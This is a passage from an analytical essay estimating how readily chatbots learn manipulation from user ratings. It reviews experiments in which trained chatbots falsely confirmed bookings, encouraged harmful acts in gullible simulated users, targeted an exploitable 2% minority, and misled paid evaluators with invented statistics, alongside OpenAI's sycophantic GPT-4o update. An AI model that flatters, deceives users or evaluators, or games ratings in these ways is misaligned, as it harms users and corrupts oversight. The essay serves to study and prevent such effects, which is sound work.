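With an effect size of 1.5, the toy policy needs about 180 conversations to learn a behaviour that starts at 1%, and about 1,800 for one that starts at 0.1%. The observed numbers are of the same order of magnitude, but this only loosely confirms the estimate, because the formula assumes small effects and 180 conversations would contain only about two examples of the behaviour.

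Keeping only the extremes also helped the chatbot learn rare behaviour. For example, if 1% of booking conversations contain a false confirmation and these get the highest ratings, they all fall in the top sixteenth and make up 16% of the approved examples.

The behaviour also appeared in three sizes of another open model, Gemma-2, although the researchers did little to adapt the training to it. In the therapy setting, it persisted when up to 75% of the training data consisted of standard safety examples. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started casting doubt on whether the user should book at all, for example by suggesting that *Swan Lake* might be too slow for them. This earned better ratings than admitting the error, and the filter often missed it.

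Some learned behaviours spread from one setting to another. The chatbot trained on action-advice also learned to lie about bookings, and simulated users in the booking setting gave it an average rating of 7.7, up from 2.9 before training. But training on bookings did not raise ratings in therapy-talk, which fell slightly. Other experiments have also found mixed evidence on how far exploitation spreads between different kinds of behaviour.

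### Whether the simulation made learning too easy

A sceptic can object that these users were unusually easy to learn from, and details of the simulation support this. The ratings contained almost no random noise, because the researchers averaged all the ratings the simulator might have given, weighted by probability, instead of drawing one. The users in a setting also followed much the same instructions, so they would have differed little in leniency. In the booking setting, those instructions included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." According to a footnote, the exploitable users in therapy-talk gave positive feedback consistently, and only when the chatbot endorsed the harmful thing they were leaning towards. Finally, every conversation got a rating.

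Because the formula squares the effect size, a smaller effect requires many more conversations. If the booking chatbot needed 3,200 conversations at an effect size of 1.5, it would have needed about 66,000 at 0.33, the estimate for flattery in live chats, and about 720,000 at 0.1. A product that collects 20,000 ratings a day would reach 66,000 in a little over three days and 720,000 in about five weeks.

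The effect size in the simulation may have been well above 1.5, since that figure is a minimum. If it was 3, both numbers are four times as large, and the product would need about two weeks or five months. The objection is therefore serious for a company that gets a few hundred ratings a day, but much less serious for one that gets tens of thousands.

The sceptic's case is also stronger in some settings than in others. Many real people would rate a therapist poorly for encouraging them to steal, and Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for all users in that setting to be exploitable. But users can't see an error that the chatbot hides, so someone falsely told that their table is booked will probably rate the chat much higher than someone told that the system is down, at least until they discover the error at the restaurant.

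The booking setting is unrealistic in that the tool always fails. Suppose instead that it fails in 2% of conversations, the chatbot lies in 1% of those, and a lie raises the rating by one standard deviation. The chatbot can learn a separate rule for these cases because the error message is in the text it reads. By the toy formula, it would need about 20,000 rated conversations. Those would contain only about four lies, so the real number could be several times larger, but a popular product could still collect that many.

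### When 2% of users were exploitable

The researchers also trained the therapy chatbot on mixed groups of users, most of whom disliked being encouraged in harmful behaviour. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. An exploitable user might believe that the chatbot's advice was infallible, while another might be willing to explore the causes of their anger. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others sensible advice.

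Ratings from exploitable users rose from 4.3 to 6.5, about half as much as when everyone was exploitable. Ratings from the others rose slightly, from 6.8 to 7.1. The others gave the chatbot trained only on exploitable users an average of 1.4, so encouraging everyone would have lowered the average rating in the mixed group by about 5 points. Encouragement would have failed an A/B test on all users, but the chatbot still learned to use it with the 2% for whom it worked, as the calculation for a responsive minority predicts.

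The chatbot had few conversations with exploitable users to learn from. Each iteration would have included about three if the researchers used 160 conversations in total, or about 38 if they used 160 for each of the twelve topics in this setting.

The profiles made it easy to recognise these users, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues. In one version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target exploitable users faster than when their profiles described them as gullible, possibly because signs of gullibility had made the original model more careful. Another version had no profiles, and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

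However, half of the users in these follow-up experiments were exploitable. A clue that the chatbot can learn when it applies to half of users may be much harder to learn when it applies to 2%. The result for 2% therefore depends on profiles that made exploitable users fairly easy to tell from the others.

### Few signs of longer strategies

The experiments provide much less evidence about influence across turns. Action-advice comes closest to testing it, because the first reply can raise the second rating by persuading the user to act. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and the simulated users then took the harmful action much more often.

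This doesn't distinguish between the two routes, though. The simulated user also rated the first reply, so encouragement could have been rewarded immediately. The second rating also depended on the harmful action being enjoyable, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Ratings were already 8.4 out of 10 before training, so this setting had the smallest gain of the four.

They also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

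The result gives some support to the premise that early moves are hard to credit. Even with consistent ratings and large effects, the method didn't find anything that worked better over ten turns. But there may have been little left to find, because a single false confirmation had already brought booking ratings to 8.3, and a longer plan could have added less than two points. To test whether a chatbot can learn a plan, researchers would need a setting where the plan raises ratings much more than any single reply does.

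### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human participants to test the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

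The people who evaluated the models gave no feedback during training. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

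Afterwards, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The tasks used 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Minimum effect size for approval |
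|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.19 |
| Questions: reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.12 |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.29 |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs, so better answers can't explain much of the rise in approval. The last column uses the fact that a yes-or-no judgement has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Its values are similar to the estimates for flattery, although they describe the total effect of training rather than the effect of one behaviour.

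With 250 items per model, the standard error of a difference in approval is up to 4.5 percentage points, so the rise of 6.0 points could be due to chance. The increases in wrong outputs accepted are much larger, and they are more relevant because they show that errors had become harder to spot.

Wen and colleagues looked at how this happened, and the behaviors they found all influence the evaluator within a single reply. The original question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. The trained one made up convincing statistics, picked misleading passages and gave consistent arguments for the wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

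### The disputed training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs could account for much of this result. Carroll also co-led the experiments on simulated thumbs, so at least one of the critics accepts that feedback can teach a model to manipulate. The three researchers found the problems while reproducing the original work, which they had planned to build on.

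The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. With GPT-4o as the judge, an estimated 86% to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument to score, without any of the passage.

In most cases, then, the policy couldn't reliably produce the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so there was little to reward except persuasive wording. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose, as in the original run. The resulting models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

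They then corrected the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a model that accepts much longer inputs. They also changed the instructions so that the policy gave its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original run.

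A further run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had originally. The new model or the new instructions must have removed that decline, but no run tested them separately.

The programming experiment had milder flaws of the same kind. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of its result.

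Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They said they hid the passage to represent weak supervision, since real evaluators don't have time to check a long document. They added that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that they themselves had neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception. They still consider the deception unintended, though they accept that others could disagree about what counts as unintended. But the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice.

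The corrected run included no human evaluators, so it didn't measure whether people had become more likely to accept the answers that were still wrong after training, about 28% of the total. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. The original study did measure the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, but its set-up made it hard for the model to improve in any way other than by becoming more convincing.

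The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it suggests that influence is easiest to learn when the model has little chance of earning a high reward honestly. In the question-answering runs, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and in the booking setting the tool always failed. A chatbot in a product can be in the same position whenever users request things it can't do or ask questions it can't answer. A developer should estimate the effect size and frequency of misleading replies separately for those conversations.

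### The GPT-4o update

The third case involved feedback from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. The whole episode lasted about three and a half days, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects.

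OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat over the following week. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals the company uses in training, but did not say the update had changed how OpenAI used them.

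In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI gave more detail and named more possible causes. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

One of the changes was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

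Combining rewards could produce such a shift. For example, suppose the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering reply by 0.1, and the reward from thumbs raises it by 0.3. If thumbs have a weight of 10% and the primary reward 90%, flattery loses 0.06 overall and training discourages it. If the weights change to 30% and 70%, flattery gains 0.02 and training encourages it, even though users like flattery just as much as before. The same shift could happen if the developer added another reward that flattery didn't affect, because this would also reduce the weight of the primary reward.

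OpenAI published no estimate of the effect of the thumbs reward alone, and didn't describe a version of the update trained without it. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a cleaner test of a reward from user feedback, because only the weight on hearts changed between its runs. The GPT-4o case still shows that a leading developer considered thumbs informative enough to use as a reward, and afterwards believed this reward had probably moved its model in the wrong direction.

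A shortage of feedback is unlikely to have been the obstacle. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them gave one thumbs-up or thumbs-down a week, the company would collect about 71,000 ratings a day. It would then take less than two days to collect the 111,000 ratings needed for an effect size of 0.02 at a frequency of 10%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, but even at a tenth of that rate, collecting the ratings would take about two weeks.

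OpenAI seems to have rewarded each reply separately. In its description of its reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and reward signals score each one. No user has seen these responses, so the thumbs ratings must have reached the policy through some kind of reward model, though OpenAI doesn't describe one. Any earlier turns in the prompt were already fixed, so, as in Meta's experiments, an early remark got no credit for raising a later rating.

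OpenAI's pre-launch tests could not separate influence from quality either. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. But such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so a model trained partly on thumbs ratings could do well in them for the same reason that it had become sycophantic. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

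Later disclosures haven't supplied the missing information. Meta's 2026 account of training its AI characters is much more detailed, but the team decided against using a direct reward from user signals, so the account can't show what such a reward would have taught the model.

### Which routes the cases support

The three cases give very different amounts of support to the three routes by which influence can raise a reward.

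| Case | Within a single reply | Across turns | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated thumbs (Williams and colleagues) | Clear, but with simulated users | Possible over two turns, no added harm over ten | Not tested |
| Paid evaluators (Wen and colleagues) | People accepted more wrong outputs, but after training with serious flaws | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Likely with real users, but mixed with other changes | Not separated | Not tested |

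Together, the cases are fairly good evidence for influence within a single reply, because their weaknesses differ and a sceptic would need a separate explanation for each result. The simulated users were too consistent, but that can't explain OpenAI's result, which came from real users. OpenAI changed several things at once, whereas the experiments on simulated thumbs ratings changed only the feedback.

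None of the cases isolates an effect across turns on real users. To do that, a developer would have to train two chatbots on ratings of whole conversations, one of them with credit only for the last reply, and compare how often each makes early remarks that raise later ratings. Williams and colleagues considered repeated training on live users too costly, and possibly unethical in the settings they had chosen.

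Influence across sessions is also untested, but it may become more relevant. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. This should discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But if the company measures satisfaction over several sessions and uses it as a reward, training could also favour responses that make users attached to the chatbot.

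## A complete estimate for one chat product

This example uses an invented chatbot whose developer has 1 million rated conversations to train on. The developer worries about three kinds of influence: a compliment in the last reply, an early remark that lowers the user's expectations (such as a warning that the question is hard), and affectionate messages that make users attached to the chatbot and bring them back later.

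All values in the table are assumptions except those in the last two columns. The developer scales the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and sets z = 2. The number of conversations needed is z² times the variance, divided by p(1 − p)d². The effect of the early remark comes from tests in short chats, so the developer raises the variance used for it from 1 to 3.25 to account for noise from later turns. The effect of flattery comes from full-length chats, so it needs no correction.

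| Behaviour | Reward | p | d | Variance | Conversations needed | With 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the last reply | Rating at the end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4,400 | Well within reach |
| Early remark that lowers expectations | Rating at the end | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.25 | 3.3 million | Out of reach |
| Affection that pays off in later sessions | Rating at the end | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough | No signal |
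| The same | Return visit | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 | 16 million | Out of reach |

The conclusion about flattery is very secure, because the developer has 225 times as many ratings as the policy needs. A million ratings would be too few only if the effect were 15 times smaller, below 0.007.

The policy may still learn a behaviour classed as "out of reach". With a million ratings, the total update has about an 87% chance of pointing towards the early remark, so the developer can't be confident either that the policy will learn the remark or that it won't. For affection rewarded by return visits, the corresponding chance is about 69%.

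The last row also depends on whether the developer counts ratings or return visits. A return visit doesn't require the user to click anything, so every conversation has an outcome. If users rate 2% of conversations, as in the logs of Google's coding assistant, the million ratings come from 50 million conversations. Learning from return visits would take a third as many.

### How well the evidence supports the inputs

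A frequency of 10% is probably too low for flattery in personal conversations. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini validated the user in 78% of its replies to a set of social questions, without any instruction to do so. At 78%, an effect of 0.1 takes only 2,300 conversations to learn.

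Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.64 points lower with the objective version than with the ordinary one. The standard deviation can't have been above about 1.65 points, so d was at least 0.4.

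The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, but the experiment was too small to show that extra flattery has no benefit. Each version had only about 50 users, and an A/B test needs about 1,600 per version to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably. The result is better evidence that the effect depends on how much the model already agrees with users. A model that agrees with most people may gain little from more praise, while one that often disagrees could gain a lot by stopping. Part of that gain could come from a warmer tone, which the experiment did not separate from agreement.

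In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice, but they often said it understood them best. This suggests that they preferred it because they felt understood, not because its answers were better.

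Even the sign of the early remark's effect is uncertain. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, showed 162 people a page that accurately described, oversold or undersold the model they were about to use. Before using it, people who had seen the underselling page rated its intelligence 0.66 standard deviations lower than those who had seen the overselling page. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present. If a remark in a chat works the same way, lowering expectations also lowers the rating, and training would teach the chatbot to oversell itself instead.

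An older experiment, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite. The researchers told people that a travel bot was modelled on, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. Hidden human workers wrote all the bot's replies. People who expected little of the bot later rated its usability at 4.02 out of 5, while those who expected a lot rated it at 3.58, a difference of about d = 0.5. An early remark with that effect would need only about 5,300 conversations.

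The hidden workers may have exceeded low expectations more easily than a language model does. Both experiments also changed how people saw the system before they used it, and a passing remark from the chatbot probably has less effect. The assumed effect is therefore only 0.02, which is still a guess.

The evidence on attachment is about what people intend to do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI that sought a relationship with its users raised their intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points, with the largest effect when the AI did this moderately. The standard deviation on a 100-point scale can't exceed 50, so d was at least 0.12, far above the 0.005 in the table. But the 0.005 is for a few affectionate messages, whereas the experiment varied the AI's whole manner. If a policy adopted that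 manner in 1% of conversations, and it affected return visits as much as intentions, about 30,000 conversations would be enough.

Developers do have reasons to care about return visits. The technology news site The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT. Even if a company doesn't train a model on return rates, it could use them to choose between versions.

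### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Conversations needed | With 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery has an effect of 0.01, not 0.1 | 440,000 | Within reach |
| The early remark appears in 10% of conversations, not 1% | 360,000 | Within reach |
| The early remark has an effect of 0.04, not 0.02 | 820,000 | Just within reach |
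| The early remark works only on a recognisable 2% of users, with an effect of 1 | 66,000 | Well within reach |
| Affection raises return visits by 0.02 standard deviations, not 0.005 | 1 million | Borderline |

The change to a responsive 2% of users matters most, because the average effect is still 0.02 and a developer who measured only the average would miss the change. The figure of 66,000 conversations is rough, since only about 1,300 of them are with responsive users, and about 13 of those contain the remark. Even if the true number were ten times as large, the developer would have enough conversations.

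### Adding a reward model or a simulated user

A reward model would make flattery even easier for the chatbot to learn. The million ratings are more than enough to train the reward model to predict higher ratings for replies that compliment the user, and it can then score as many new replies as the developer can afford.

A reward model that scored only the latest reply, as Meta's did, would not help with the early remark. One that scored whole conversations could give the remark credit, but it would first have to learn the remark's effect from about 3.3 million ratings. A developer who collects a million ratings every three months would have enough after ten months, if earlier versions of the chatbot made the remark about as often.

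End-of-chat ratings give a reward model no signal about attachment. Return visits would provide one, and something that happens sooner than a return visit might too. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took the second approach at the chatbot company Chai. They trained a reward model on signals from users' interactions and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This isn't evidence of attachment, because the chatbot may simply have become more enjoyable.

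With a simulated user, the developer can get as many ratings as it will pay for, so the effect size becomes the main uncertainty. The chatbot can easily learn flattery if the simulator rates it highly, but some simulators, such as Huang's, would reward it less than people do. The chatbot could also learn to make the early remark, because simulated ratings are cheap and probably less noisy, but only if the expectations set by the remark affect the simulator's rating. The ratings would provide no signal for attachment unless the developer simulated a series of sessions in which the same user remembered the earlier ones.

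### Errors that would overturn a verdict

Estimating d from a correlation can change the number of conversations needed by a factor of hundreds. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between how well a chatbot met expectations on the first prompt and the user's satisfaction with the whole session. If half of users had their expectations met and half didn't, that would correspond to a d of about 0.3. A developer who used this figure for the early remark would conclude that 13,000 conversations are needed instead of 3.3 million. But people who are easy to please may be happier with both the first answer and the session, which would inflate the correlation. The developer would discover the mistake after adding the remark to randomly chosen conversations and finding a smaller difference in ratings.

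The opposite mistake is a false "out of reach", which happens when the average hides a responsive minority. The developer can catch it by testing likely groups separately. An A/B test needs about 130,000 conversations per version to detect an average effect of 0.02 in full-length chats, but only about 52 to detect an effect of 1 within the responsive group. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem after training. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, 2% of whom were exploitable, and found that it scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

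A developer can also mistake bias for noise. Users often disagree about the same reply, and averaging many ratings reduces that noise, but it doesn't remove their shared liking for agreement. If flattering and plain replies are assigned at random, this bias shows up as a lead for the flattering ones that persists as the data accumulate. The bias is easier to miss because the signal can still be useful. OpenAI noted, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

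The developer's estimate of the frequency p can be badly wrong if it comes from the wrong prompts. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. At an effect size of 0.1, the policy needs about 5,400 conversations if the frequency is 8%, compared with 40,000 if it is 1%. Sorting the counts by topic reveals the problem. The right sample is the conversations that users rated, because the policy learns only from those. An old count may also be too low. In Claude's thumbs data, the share of conversations with this potential rose during 2025, most sharply from around June.

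Finally, a developer who trains a chatbot using a reward model may count only the latest ratings and forget the older ones the reward model learned from. The training records will show how many ratings the reward model learned from and how many replies it has scored.

### What to measure first

Before arguing that its ratings are too weak to teach influence, a developer should collect these measurements:

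1. The effect of each behaviour on the actual reward, from conversations chosen at random and as long as those in training. For the early remark, the effect has to be below about 0.036 for a million ratings to be too few. If a test gives an estimate of 0.02, it needs about 95,000 conversations per version to rule out 0.036.
2. The same effect within each group of users that the model could recognise, with a second test of any group that seems responsive.
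3. The frequency of each behaviour in rated conversations, by topic, with new counts as training changes the model.
4. Second ratings of the same conversations by the same users, to estimate random noise, and judgements of answer quality by informed people, to find bias.
5. Users' expectations before they rate. Morabito and colleagues recommend a short questionnaire alongside the rating, so that the developer can separate the effect of expectations from that of the answer.
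6. Return visits by users who did and did not get the behaviour, over several weeks, if return visits affect either the reward or the choice between versions.
7. The total number of ratings behind the reward, including old ones, and the effect of each behaviour on the scores of any reward model or simulated user.
8. The frequency of each behaviour before and after a small trial run, on the same prompts and separately for each group. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
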